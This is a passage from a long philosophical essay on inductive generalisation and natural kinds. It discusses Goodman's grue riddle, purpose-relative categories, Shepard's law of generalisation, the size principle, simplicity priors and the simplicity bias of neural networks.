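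On this view, naturalness is a matter of degree. Samples of water have a great deal in common, things discovered on a Tuesday have very little, and samples of jade can fall somewhere in between. People once used "fish" for any animal that lived in water, including whales and starfish. Valero ranks that category above "wet creature" because it supports some predictions, such as that the animal needs water to survive. He ranks it below the modern category of cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, which supports more interesting generalisations. A theory that only divides categories into natural and non-natural can't express both comparisons.

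Critics have looked for respectable scientific categories that aren't very projectible. Quayshawn Spencer chose element 117, tennessine, because chemists had made only six atoms of it, none of which lasted a second. Valero answers that having so few, short-lived atoms limits what people can observe, not what is true of the element. Physical models predict that it melts between 350 and 550 °C and has a density of 7.1 to 7.3 grams per cubic centimetre.

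Magnus uses the example of a deep-sea fish, the seadevil *Linophryne arborifera*. The males are about a fifth the size of the females, and people long thought they were parasites on the females' bodies. A specimen of one sex therefore reveals little about the anatomy of the other. Valero replies that males and females still share their ancestry, their habitat and some anatomical traits. This seems enough to make the species a projectible category, but "female seadevil" is clearly a better category for predicting body size. Even if naturalness comes in degrees, a learner still has to consider which property it is trying to predict.

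A more serious objection is that Valero has only renamed the problem, which was why we should extend "green" and not "grue" to unexamined emeralds. If "natural" just means "projectible", calling green more natural amounts to predicting that inferences about green will turn out better, and that is what needed explaining. Hilary Kornblith, whom Slater quotes, argues that without divine intervention, induction can work only if something in nature binds the properties together.

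Valero could reply that there is no single explanation. The structure of copper atoms explains why "copper" is projectible, interbreeding helps explain why "tiger" is, and for the fruit flies it may be enough that little has disturbed their inheritance. This is a reasonable defence of using "natural" as a general word for categories that work, but it helps only someone who already knows how well they work. A learner has to choose a category before seeing the new cases. Boyd's account is more useful for making that choice, because a learner can apply it by looking for a cause that also acts on those cases.

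### When the causes change

A cause that holds a cluster together in one setting may not operate in another. Slater notes that the properties of certain types of cell may be stable inside the body but not in a laboratory dish. A biologist could then extend the category from one person's liver cells to another's, but might go wrong in extending it to cells grown in a dish.

Natural selection can also break up a cluster. Slater describes a bird species whose environment favours short and long beaks over medium ones, which biologists call *disruptive selection*. Suppose that most of the birds start with medium beaks, sing the same song and nest in the same kind of tree. Interbreeding helps keep these properties together, because the chicks of a short-beaked and a long-beaked parent tend to have medium beaks. An observer who hears the song can safely predict a medium beak.

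Then the plants with medium-sized seeds die out, leaving only small seeds and large ones. Birds with medium beaks now feed less well and raise fewer chicks. Over many generations, short and long beaks become common and medium ones rare. If the birds also begin to choose mates with beaks like their own, the two groups stop interbreeding, and their songs and nesting habits can diverge too. The old category eventually splits into two. An observer who kept extending the old category would hear the familiar song and expect a medium beak, which hardly any birds still have.

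A learner who studied thousands of the birds alive just after the plants died out would still have found the usual connection between song and beak, because those birds hatched under the old conditions and had the old cluster of properties. To foresee the change, the learner would have needed to know about the seeds or to have seen what happened to similar birds elsewhere.

Slater doesn't conclude that treating such a species as a natural kind is a mistake. A conservation biologist with a ten-year plan can rely on the category because beaks will change very little in that time, but someone who studies the origin of species can't assume that it will last. The two can agree on every fact about the birds, including how fast the cluster is breaking up, and still disagree about whether the category is stable enough, because they need it for different purposes.

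## The view that categories depend on purposes

The conservation biologist and the student of evolution can agree on the facts about the birds and still want to use the category for different purposes. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that what people do with a category, or want to do with it, is a large part of what makes it the right one to extend.

### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution to his riddle was an early version of this idea. In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he looks at the history of words rather than at emeralds. People have used "green" many times to generalise from things they had examined to things they hadn't, and they have hardly ever used "grue" that way, so "green" is much better *entrenched*.

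Goodman's rule applies to pairs of hypotheses. If two hypotheses fit everything observed so far but conflict about unexamined cases, and one uses a much better entrenched word, we should drop the other. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" conflict in this way, and "green" is much better entrenched than "grue," so we should drop the second hypothesis.

Past success alone can't distinguish "green" from "grue", because predictions using "grue" would have done just as well before t. We can distinguish them only by the record of which predictions people actually made. Words that apply to the same things share this record, so a new synonym for "green" is immediately as well entrenched as "green".

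Scientists can still introduce new words under a rule that favours old ones, because the rule applies only when two hypotheses conflict, and new words can inherit entrenchment from related ones. For example, nobody may ever have generalised about "marbles in this bag", but people have long generalised about bags of marbles, so the new phrase inherits entrenchment from the older one.

The history of a word has no obvious bearing on the colour of a stone. Under Goodman's entrenchment rule, people who had always generalised with "grue" would expect the next emeralds to be blue. Goodman could accept this because he thought an inference is justified by showing that it follows rules that fit our considered practice, and that no deeper justification was available. Children can at least use entrenchment as a guide, because adults teach them words along with the examples, but a machine that has only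 fifty labelled examples has no record of how words have been used. A long record can also support a category that people later want to revise, as it did when "fish" included whales.

### A cook's kinds and a botanist's

W. V. Quine gave a different answer to the riddle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that projectible words are those that stand for kinds, which he took to be sets of similar things. But things can be similar in many respects, and which respects matter may depend on the classifier.

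In 1981 the philosopher John Dupré developed this view into a theory he called *promiscuous realism*. The theory is realist because it holds that the similarities between things exist whatever anyone thinks about them. Dupré calls it promiscuous because these similarities are numerous and cut across one another, and he denies that any one set of them is the uniquely natural basis for categories.

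Some of Dupré's examples are plants that people eat. Botanists put garlic and onions in a single genus, *Allium*, and when he was writing they commonly put that genus in the lily family, along with tulips. A cook has good reason to distinguish garlic from onions, and even better reason to distinguish both from tulips. Botanists classify these plants by ancestry and cooks by flavour, and both are facts about the plants. Botanists have since moved garlic and onions to the amaryllis family, which made no difference to cooking.

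Monists, who oppose this view, think there is only one correct way to divide the world into kinds. They can accept that some kinds contain others, as carbon contains diamond, but not that kinds overlap in any other way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a biological example that is hard to fit into this scheme. Biologists who study breeding sort organisms into species, while ecologists also sort them by what they eat. One ecological group, organisms that live on decomposing matter, includes fungi, worms and some bacteria. An earthworm belongs to both that group and its species, but its closest relatives include animals that eat something else. Ecologists would lose predictions if they gave up the group.

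Promiscuous realism makes it hard to decide which categories are not real kinds. If serving a purpose were enough, "footwear under $100" would be as real a kind as garlic, because it serves a shopper's purpose.

### Kinds for a domain of enquiry

In *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds*, Magnus (2012) thinks Plato's image of carving nature at its joints misleads people because a butcher has only one project. Scientists may describe the same pig as a collection of molecules, of cells or of metabolic systems, and none of these descriptions is more natural than the others. In his view, the world has so many joints that scientists could not cut along all of them in a single enquiry.

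He therefore doesn't ask whether a category is natural in general. He asks whether it is natural for a particular *domain*, meaning the things and events that some enquiry is about. A category is a natural kind for a domain if two conditions hold:

- Scientists who classify things with it can predict and explain what happens in the domain.
- They couldn't do so with a classification that left it out.

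The second condition does the most to restrict which categories count as natural kinds. Without it, anyone could add "unicorn" to the categories of biology, and since biology would still succeed, "unicorn" would count as a natural kind. The condition also excludes domains in which success is too easy, such as Magnus's example of how to spend a satisfying afternoon in San Diego. Countless ways of dividing up the options would lead to a good afternoon, so we learn nothing about the structure of the world from any one of them.

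The second condition, taken strictly, would leave many sciences with no natural kinds, because more than one classification often works. Magnus therefore treats naturalness as a matter of degree. A category is natural for a domain to the extent that people have to recognise it to succeed there.

A domain can also settle comparisons that Valero's measure leaves open. For example, one category may support a few very reliable predictions, while another supports those and others, but all less reliably. If the domain includes only the properties that the first category predicts, the first category is better.

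How useful a category is depends on the domain. Traditional Indian astronomy, for example, recognises nine *graha*, a word that people now translate as "planet": the Sun, the Moon, the five planets visible to the naked eye, and the two points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's. The two points aren't objects, but eclipses happen only when the Sun and Moon are near them, so an astronomer who wants to predict eclipses has to track them along with the rest. A category that groups Jupiter with the Sun and two empty points in the sky is no use to someone who wants to know how planets form.

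Magnus argues that domains have to fit together, in reply to the possible objection that people can rescue any category by inventing a domain for it. Molecular biologists can't classify as they please, because their categories have to connect with those of chemistry and cell biology. People also can't create a domain by lumping subjects together, since nobody could investigate cosmology and macroeconomics as a single field.

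Magnus also disagrees with the philosopher Edouard Machery about the category "life". Evolutionary biologists, who study organisms on Earth, need a different definition from astrobiologists, who want to recognise life elsewhere. Machery concludes that life isn't a natural kind, while Magnus concludes that there may be several natural kinds that share the name. Magnus's view seems better, because each group of scientists chooses its own question but can still be right or wrong about which categories answer it.

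### Psychiatric diagnosis

It is much less clear how far the world constrains psychiatric categories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that depression may have nothing like an element's atomic structure, but something still has to explain why depression is a legitimate scientific category and hysteria isn't.

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, lists nine symptoms of major depression. A patient needs at least five of them over the same two weeks, including either low mood or loss of interest. 227 different combinations of symptoms meet this requirement, and two patients who qualify can have only one symptom in common.

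This may still be a property cluster of Boyd's type, but researchers haven't found a single mechanism that produces all 227 combinations. A doctor wants the diagnosis to show whom a treatment will help, an insurer needs it to give a yes or a no, and a geneticist wants it to pick out a group of people whose illness has the same cause. In 2013 Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, announced that the institute would move its research away from the DSM's categories because they rest on symptoms. Doctors kept using the categories. Dupré and Magnus can both say that this was reasonable, since the doctors and the researchers were trying to predict different things.

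Grief is a harder case. Until 2013, the manual told doctors not to diagnose depression in most people who had lost someone in the previous two months, even if they had five of the symptoms. The fifth edition removed this exception. Defenders of the exception feared that doctors would treat ordinary grief as an illness, while its critics feared that seriously ill people would go without help.

Part of this dispute is factual. Researchers can find out whether bereaved people with five symptoms recover, relapse and respond to treatment as other depressed people do. But a study of symptoms can't measure how bad it is to treat a healthy mourner compared with turning away a sick one. If that comparison can properly affect where doctors draw the line, then purposes help determine the answer as well as the question.

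### Whether a boundary can be wrong

Three bloggers have argued about this at length, mostly using whales and dolphins.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Where to Draw the Boundary?* (2008), attacks the idea that people can define words however they like. He invents the word "electromugnetism", which covers lightning, compasses and Franz Mesmer's "animal magnetism" (now known as hypnosis) but leaves out light. Anyone who asked how electromugnetism works would make no progress, because the category groups unrelated things and omits a related one. Yudkowsky considers it a wrong word, and he says a list of fish that includes dolphins is wrong too. He tells anyone who replies that a list can't be mistaken to "stop playing nitwit games".

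The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that categories depend on purposes in *The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories* (2014; opening reproduced in Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019). The essay begins with people who try to refute the Bible by pointing out that the "big fish" that swallowed Jonah was a whale. Alexander answers that even if the ancient Hebrews had sequenced the genome of every animal in the sea, they would not have been wrong to call a whale a fish. He imagines a King Solomon who has one ministry for water animals and another for land animals, and who would gain nothing by replacing them with a Ministry of Mammals.

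*Borders Are Subjective* quotes passages in which Alexander compares categories to national borders. It is a fact that the Zambezi is full of hippos, but which country owns the river is negotiable. Likewise, it is a fact that whales have little hairs, but whether they are fish is negotiable. He accepts that some borders are much stupider than others because they fail to achieve what people wanted from them, but he says even a stupid border is never "factually incorrect".

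Alexander used his whale example to address a current political question, whether to count transgender people as the gender they identify with, and he argued that kindness was a good reason to do so. Zack Davis disagreed and wrote *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) in reply. He explains in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* that he mentioned neither Alexander nor gender in the reply because he wanted the argument to be about categories in general.

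In that reply, Davis gives up part of Yudkowsky's position. Ancient sailors had a good reason to group dolphins with salmon. Someone who knows only that dolphins live in water can correctly predict that they have fins and a streamlined body. But 97 per cent of known fish species lay eggs, and anyone who extended that to dolphins would be wrong. Dolphins belong to one cluster based on shape and habitat and to another based on how animals breed and feed their young, and both clusters exist. What people value can determine which properties they look at, but not which of those properties go together.

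Davis illustrates the limit with two maps. A political map may leave out mountains because its readers don't need them. A mapmaker who leaves Everest off a map of mountains because his sister died there has made a worse map of mountains.

Alexander and Davis disagree less than they seem to, since Alexander admits that some categories serve their purposes badly, and Davis admits that more than one can serve well. If "wrong" means "false", Alexander has a point, because a boundary by itself makes no claim, but people use boundaries to make predictions, which can be false.

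Later exchanges showed that even the standard example is less clear-cut than Yudkowsky assumed. *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* quotes Soares as arguing that "fish" naturally means "all the swimmy creatures". In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*, Davis considers the related objection that only specialists care about ancestry, so it is an arbitrary basis for everyone else's words. He replies that common ancestry makes animals alike in far more ways than a common habitat does. A dolphin resembles a tuna largely in shape, but its lungs, milk, bones and genes are much more like a cow's.

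This is a good reason to prefer "mammal" when we don't yet know which properties will matter. But it doesn't justify Yudkowsky's corrected list, which still included both trout and sharks. Trout are more closely related to people than to sharks, so any group that contains all the descendants of the common ancestor of trout and sharks also contains people and dolphins.

*Cutting the World at Its Joints* (Najafi and Burnett, 2007) discusses an early nineteenth-century trial over whether a whale was legally a fish. A New York law required inspectors to check fish oil, and a merchant refused to pay for the inspection of his whale oil. The jury decided against him. Anatomists had already begun to group whales with land mammals, but whale anatomy couldn't establish which oil the legislature had wanted inspected.

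### The cost of moving a boundary

When the purpose is prediction, we can calculate how much a badly placed boundary worsens the predictions. Suppose a factory sorts 100 objects. Fifty are blue and contain vanadium, and 50 are red and contain palladium. A sorter labels each object "blue-type" or "red-type" and sends the list of labels to a buyer, who never sees the objects and wants to know which metal each contains.

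If the labels follow the colours, the buyer can tell from the label which metal is inside. The two metals are equally common, so the contents have an entropy of 1 bit. The label removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between label and contents is also 1 bit.

Now the sorter relabels ten of the red objects as blue-type:

| | Vanadium | Palladium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue-type** | 50 | 10 | 60 |
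| **Red-type** | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The same calculation as for the two coin tosses shows how much the labels now tell the buyer:

- H(contents) = 1 bit, since there are still 50 objects with each metal.
- H(label) = −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits.
- H(contents, label) = −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 1.36 bits.
- I(contents; label) ≈ 1 + 0.97 − 1.36 = 0.61 bits.

With ten objects moved, the labels give the buyer about 0.39 fewer bits of information per object. Objects labeled "red-type" are still always palladium, but those labeled "blue-type" are now vanadium only five times in six. A buyer who makes the best guess from each label will identify 90 objects correctly instead of 100.

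The sorter loses nothing, because anyone who can see that an object is red still knows that it contains palladium. Davis similarly argues that people who say they have redefined a word but keep making the old predictions are still using the old category without naming it. People who have only the word do lose information. In Davis's example, two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and a grand title. Companies then give grand titles to half of the low-paid jobs. This reduces the information that a title gives about pay from 0.92 bits to 0.25, so a job-seeker who reads only the titles is worse off.

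It is easy to confuse the claim that purposes determine which variables to predict with the claim that they determine the boundary once those variables are fixed. The calculation in the factory example tests only the second claim, because the example fixes the variable as the metal inside. If predicting the metal is the only purpose, the objects determine the best boundary, whatever the sorter wants.

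The example does not refute the first claim, as a small addition shows. Suppose all the blue objects and the ten relabelled red ones are egg-shaped, and the other 40 red ones are cubes. A buyer who needs to know the shape to order the right boxes gets only 0.61 bits from the original labels but the full 0.97 from the new ones, so the relabelling helps this buyer even though it harmed another.

The second claim can still be true when people use a category to decide what to do. If 5 in every 100 mushrooms of some type are poisonous and no one can tell which, "edible" is the better prediction about any one of them, but a sensible forager still puts them all with the mushrooms not to eat. That boundary depends on how much worse it is to be poisoned than to miss a meal, and on the share of mushrooms that are poisonous, which stays the same however hungry the forager is. Similarly, in the argument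 about grief, doctors can reasonably move the line because one mistake is worse than the other, as long as they don't also change their estimate of how often each mistake happens.

People also draw some boundaries so that everyone can agree on which cases fall inside them. A voting age of 18 is a poor guide to political maturity, but any official can check a date of birth. A boundary that followed maturity more closely would be worse for running an election.

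This view assumes that the learner knows the purpose. Someone who has only seen garlic, onions and leeks labelled "in" can't tell whether the teacher is a cook or a botanist, and the two would label an ornamental *Allium* from a flower bed differently. Even knowing the purpose doesn't solve Goodman's riddle. A jeweller who plans to buy emeralds after time t knows that their colour matters, but that is no reason to trust "green" over "grue".

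## The view that the learner's bias picks the category

The jeweller will expect green emeralds anyway, and so would almost anyone else who had seen a few hundred of them. Children don't need to be taught to avoid grue. Perhaps people find some categories easier to extend than others before they see any examples, and this inductive bias determines which category they extend.

### An inborn sense of similarity

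Quine's *Natural Kinds* (1969) gave this idea its classic form. He starts with the grue puzzle and one from the philosopher Carl Hempel. A black raven supports the law that all ravens are black. By the same reasoning, a green leaf supports the law that all non-black things are non-ravens, since it is neither black nor a raven. The two laws are logically equivalent, so the leaf should also support the law that all ravens are black. Quine answers that non-black things, like grue things, don't form a kind, so a few of them are poor evidence about the rest. He thinks people can tell which things form kinds because they have an "innate flair" for it.

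This flair depends on a sense of similarity. The online article *Natural kind* quotes a passage in which Quine imagines rewarding an animal for responding to a red circle. The animal will then respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. If it didn't already find the ellipse more like the circle, all stimuli would be equally alike to it, and it could never form a habit. The learner that treated all 2^1024 categories as equally probable was in the same position.

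Quine thought natural selection explained why this inborn sense of similarity works. Animals that group poisonous berries with nourishing ones leave fewer descendants. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that the sense changes as a person grows up, splits into several standards of similarity, and eventually gives way in science to standards based on theory. Khalidi similarly argues that the categories that mattered in our evolutionary history are not always those of the mature sciences.

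### Shepard's law

In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), the psychologist Roger Shepard measures the similarity of stimuli by their distance in a "psychological space", where two stimuli are close together if people or animals tend to respond to them in the same way. The probability of carrying a response over from one stimulus to another falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them. If one unit of distance halves the probability, two units reduce it to a quarter and three to an eighth.

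The method for placing the points assumes only that similarity falls as distance grows, not how steeply. The exponential shape is therefore a finding, even though the space used to predict people's responses was itself built from their responses.

Experiments have supported this shape. *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization* reports that bees that had found food at one spot generalised to other spots as the law predicts, for both the distance and the direction of a landmark. Testing the law on realistic pictures takes much more work, because 100 pictures need about 10,000 comparisons. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) reports a test with 605,019 human judgments of natural images, which also supported the law.

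Shepard also explained why the law should hold. Suppose a bird eats a caterpillar and falls ill. The bird can assume that this caterpillar lies in a region of its psychological space containing the ones that cause illness, but it doesn't know the region's position or size. It has to estimate the chance that the region also contains the next caterpillar.

The calculation is short if caterpillars differ in only one respect, such as length. The region is then an interval of some size s. If it contains the first caterpillar and could lie anywhere around it, the chance that it also contains one at distance d is 1 − d/s when d is less than s, and zero otherwise. The bird doesn't know s, so it has to average over the possible sizes. If the probability density for size s is s·e^(−s), the average is

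∫ (1 − d/s) · s·e^(−s) ds = e^(−d), with the integral running from d to infinity.

Other reasonable assumptions about the sizes of the regions give nearly exponential curves. The curves decline smoothly because the bird is uncertain where the edge lies, even though every region it considers has a sharp edge.

Shepard's law does not specify which stimuli are close together in psychological space, where distances can differ a good deal from physical ones. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) give the example of musical pitch, which people represent as a kind of spiral staircase, with notes an octave apart directly above one another. People therefore generalise between these notes more than their frequencies would suggest. A learner that represented green stones from before t as close to blue stones from after t could follow Shepard's law perfectly and still expect emeralds to be blue after t.

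### Convex regions

The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors used spaces like Shepard's to say which categories are natural. *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World* (Scholz 2025) explains the proposal with colour, whose three dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness. Each possible colour is a point, and "green" is a region. Gärdenfors requires the region of a natural concept to be *convex*, which means that if two points are in it, so is every point between them. If two shades are green, every shade between them has to be green too.

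Convexity helps a learner because anything that lies between two examples of a concept also belongs to it. A learner can also form convex concepts with little memory, by storing one typical example of each colour and giving every new shade the name of the nearest one. With ordinary straight-line distance, this always divides the space into convex regions. Scholz describes the idea that colour concepts are convex because minds have limited memory and have to balance the information they keep against the effort of keeping it.

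Grue fails the test in a space that combines hue with the date of first examination. A green stone first examined the day before t and a blue stone first examined ten years after t are both grue. Slightly bluish green stones first examined a year after t lie between them, but these are bleen.

But in a space with a grue–bleen dimension in place of hue, grue is convex and green is not. Gärdenfors can reply that he is describing human concepts, and people's spaces do have a hue dimension. According to Scholz, Gärdenfors opposes strong realism and ties knowledge to practical interests such as survival, so he needn't claim that the hue dimension belongs to the world itself.

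Requiring categories to be convex also leaves far too many candidates. Five shades of green lie inside countless convex regions, from the smallest one that encloses them to all of colour space. The learner still has to decide how far the category extends beyond its examples.

### The size principle

The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this decision with a game about numbers. Someone thinks of a rule that accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and gives four examples that fit it: 16, 8, 2 and 64. Most people will guess that the rule is "powers of two", but "even numbers" also fits all four examples.

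The *size principle* explains the guess. Wu, Meder and Schulz (2024), in *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, present it using Bayes' rule. The probability of a hypothesis after seeing the examples is proportional to its *prior*, the probability it had beforehand, times its *likelihood*, the probability of getting these examples if the hypothesis is true. If the teacher picks n examples at random from a category with |h| members, each has probability 1/|h|, so the likelihood is 1/|h|ⁿ. The likelihood is zero if any example lies outside the category.

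There are 50 even numbers up to 100, but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. One example favours powers of two over even numbers by 50/6, or about 8 to 1, and four examples favour them by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Someone choosing even numbers at random would be very unlikely to pick four powers of two.

The same calculation favours some much stranger categories.

| Category | Members | Likelihood compared with "powers of two" |
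|---|---|---|
| Even numbers up to 100 | 50 | about 1/4,800 |
| Powers of two from 2 to 64 | 6 | 1 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | about 2 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | about 5 |

The four examples are (6/5)⁴, or about 2, times as likely under "powers of two except 32" as under "powers of two", and they are more likely still under the bare list of examples. A learner that relied on likelihood alone would therefore never extend a category beyond its examples. Only the prior can exclude these categories. If the learner starts out considering "powers of two" a thousand times as probable as the version without 32, it still favors "powers of two" by about 480 to 1 after four examples. The two become equally probable after about 38 examples, none of them 32, which seems a reasonable point to start doubting that 32 belongs.

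The principle also depends on how the teacher chose the examples. If the teacher draws numbers from 1 to 100 at random and then says whether each fits the rule, the answers are equally likely under every category that matches them, so a category's size makes no difference. This is why the fifty labelled objects in the counting argument did not favour small categories. Wu and colleagues point out that parents and teachers usually choose examples from inside the category, so a child who hears "dog" can reasonably use the principle.

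Shepard's law covers generalisation from one stimulus to another, and the size principle extends it to several examples at once. Suppose "even numbers" and "powers of two" are the only candidates and start out equally probable. After the single example 16, the chance that 10 fits the rule is about 11 per cent, and after all four examples it is about 0.02 per cent. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (2017) notes that people's judgments also narrow in this way as examples accumulate, and proposes the principle as a candidate second law of generalisation. But the principle can't explain where the prior comes from.

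### Simplicity as a prior

"Powers of two except 32" takes longer to describe than "powers of two". This suggests a general prior in which a category's probability halves with every extra bit in its description. A pattern's *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, so the prior is proportional to 2^(−K). If describing the exception takes ten extra bits, the category without 32 starts out about a thousand times less probable.

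The same prior counts against grue. If t could be any one of 32,768 (2^15) days, or about ninety years, specifying the day takes 15 bits. "Green" needs no date, so each dated version of grue starts out at least 32,768 times less probable than green.

The 15-bit penalty for specifying a date makes each dated version of grue less probable, but it doesn't make a switch at some point less probable, because there are 32,768 possible dates and their probabilities add up. The only penalty left is for the bits needed to say that there is a switch and to name the second colour. If that takes another ten bits, the learner gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 against a switch at some point in the ninety years, and about 33 million to 1 against a switch on any particular day. So it can be confident that emeralds will still be green tomorrow, but it hasn't ruled out grue altogether. A memorable date, such as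 the first day of a century, might also take far fewer than 15 bits to describe, which would make that version of grue less improbable than the others.

A simple category can be wrong, like the weight range that fitted the child's five chairs. People seem to make this kind of mistake. Thalmann and Schulz describe an experiment by Vermaercke and colleagues, who taught people and rats two ways of sorting pictures. One depended on a simple rule and the other on combining two features. Both species learned both ways equally well. On new pictures, the rats did about as well with the second way as with the first, but the people did much worse with the second. In a similar task by Donkin and colleagues, about a third of the participants relied on a simple rule that clearly didn't fit the categories.

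### Which language to measure in

The length of a description depends on the language. In a programming language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, the description of green must include a date, which makes it 15 bits longer than the description of grue.

The usual defence is that the choice of language changes description lengths by at most a constant. If a program of c bits translates one language into another, anything that takes K bits in the first takes at most K + c in the second, because one can put the translator in front of the first description. The constant is the same for every hypothesis, however complicated.

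This is a good defence for a learner with plenty of data. Suppose the learner predicts by a weighted majority vote of its remaining hypotheses, and drops each hypothesis that gets a case wrong. Every mistake then removes at least half of the remaining weight. A true hypothesis is never dropped, so if it starts with a weight of 2^(−K), the learner can make at most K mistakes. Using the grue language raises that limit by about 15. But the translator between the two languages has to contain the date t, so the constant is at least as large as the whole difference between green and grue. Fifteen extra mistakes may not matter over a lifetime, but the limit doesn't guarantee that the jeweller will be right about the first emerald after t.

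Scorzato generalises the objection by writing a theory as "Ξ = 0", where Ξ bundles together all of the theory's assumptions. This is as short as Lewis's "everything is F". He answers that a short formulation counts only if it is also *empirically equivalent* to the original, meaning that people can use it to measure the same things with the same precision.

He argues that the result of a single direct measurement is always a central value with a convex range of error around it. A thermometer may read 20 degrees, give or take one, but never "either 20 or 30, give or take one". Suppose someone measures the colour of an emerald at almost exactly time t, with a good colorimeter and a clock accurate to a second. The result is "green, within a second of t". In the language of grue and bleen, this becomes "grue if it was just before t, bleen if it was just after", which is two separate ranges. So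 people work out grue from a colour and a time. A theory that uses grue has to include those two measurements and a definition, which makes it longer.

A defender of grue might try to build a device that detects grue directly. Scorzato replies that the device would either be less precise than a colorimeter and a clock, making the grue theory less accurate, or need new laws of physics with at least one additional quantity, making the theory more complex.

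He applies the same test to a running joke in Germany that the city of Bielefeld doesn't exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. A believer can define "Ξ-people" as everyone except those who claim to have lived in Bielefeld, and then say that Ξ-people rarely lie. That claim is as short as the ordinary assumption that people rarely lie. But to use the word throughout science and history, the believer would have to find out whether each participant in every survey had ever claimed to live in Bielefeld, and nobody has collected that information.

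This breaks the symmetry between green and grue by appealing to the learner's own senses. An animal's eyes or a robot's camera determine what it can measure directly, whatever words its teachers use. The answer still relies on facts about light and clocks, as Norton's did. Scorzato also does not claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true of the future. He assumes that simpler theories are preferable, and tests his account by whether it matches the choices on which scientists broadly agree.

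### Simplicity in neural networks

Neural networks have a simplicity bias that nobody deliberately gave them. A large network can fit almost any set of labels, yet it often avoids the trouble that the learner in the counting argument has. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

They used objects with seven yes/no attributes, which gives 128 possible objects and 2^128 possible categories, or about 3 × 10^38. Their network had ten layers, each 40 units wide. Before training it, they set its internal weights at random 100 million times and recorded which category it computed each time. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so they estimated it from how well a category's list of 128 answers compresses.

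Simple categories came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a category fell roughly as 2^(−K), as it does in the simplicity prior. The researchers could also weaken the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, which let them test whether the bias, rather than some other feature of the network, was responsible for good predictions.

Researchers trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 objects until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 categories fit the training examples perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test, as the counting argument predicts. When the true category was simple, the strongly biased networks made the fewest errors and the weakly biased ones made significantly more. When it was very complex, both did badly.

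Even the weakly biased networks were about 10^25 times more likely to produce one of the simplest categories than an average one. This wasn't enough to make them favor simple categories overall, because the number of categories doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each category halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a category of any given complexity. If the probability falls only slightly more slowly, say as 2^(−0.8K) for complexity K, complex categories are more likely overall because there are so many more of them. Together, the categories with a complexity of 100 bits are then about a thousand times more probable than those with 50.

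In another test, the researchers trained the learners on 100 objects and banned every category above a chosen level of complexity. All the learners did best when the limit equalled the true category's complexity. As the limit rose, the random learner's errors grew steadily, but those of the strongly biased network hardly changed, which suggests that a learner with the right preferences doesn't need a short list of candidate categories.

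Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with standard image datasets. On 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits, strongly biased networks did clearly better, but their advantage shrank when the researchers scrambled a quarter or a half of the training labels. These networks were small and plain. The researchers say they are explaining why large networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others. They expect that much of the success of models like GPT-4 comes from other biases that arise during training.

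Which categories are simple for a network also depends on how engineers describe the objects to it. Suppose two of the seven attributes are "green" and "examined before t", and every training example was examined before t. A network biased toward simple categories should learn to copy the "green" attribute, and so extend green. If the engineers supply "grue" in place of "green", the same network should copy "grue" instead.

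### Why the bias suits this world

On this view, a learner will extend the category its bias favours. But a different bias would favour a different category, and the view does not yet explain why either category should give better predictions. Mingard and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that their strongly biased, weakly biased and random learners would do equally badly on average over all possible categories. The strong bias helps only because the categories people ask networks to learn are mostly simple.

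For animals, the usual explanation of this bias is natural selection. Shepard suggested that evolution had "internalised" facts about the world, including the fact that similar things tend to have the same consequences. Kubovy and Epstein (2001), in *Internalization*, call this a metaphor we can live without. They criticise Shepard's work on how people see motion, accepting that his geometry describes perception well but denying that this shows the geometry is in anyone's mind. The same caution applies to generalisation, since bees can generalise along an exponential curve without having inherited any knowledge about kinds.

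Selection can favour a useful habit without any such knowledge, so this criticism leaves Quine's explanation standing. A more awkward problem is that selection has acted only on past cases, and past success can't distinguish green from grue, just as it couldn't for Goodman's entrenchment. Quine knew he was using a scientific generalisation, Darwin's, to explain why generalising works. He didn't mind, because he thought philosophy had no firmer basis than science. His explanation is a fair account of how people came to have their bias, but it assumes that the regularities that shaped our ancestors will continue.

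Mingard and colleagues argue that because networks have succeeded on a broad range of scientific problems, the networks' biases must reflect something deep about the structure of the natural world. This is plausible, although those problems aren't a random sample of nature.

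## The view that the environment supplies the candidates

Useful biases may reflect the structure of the world, but a learner can pick up much of that structure by observation rather than being born with it. A child sees thousands of things before it can talk, most of them unlabelled. Some researchers think these observations already give the child a short list of candidate categories, so it needs labelled examples only to pick one from the list.

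### What a child knows before it hears the word

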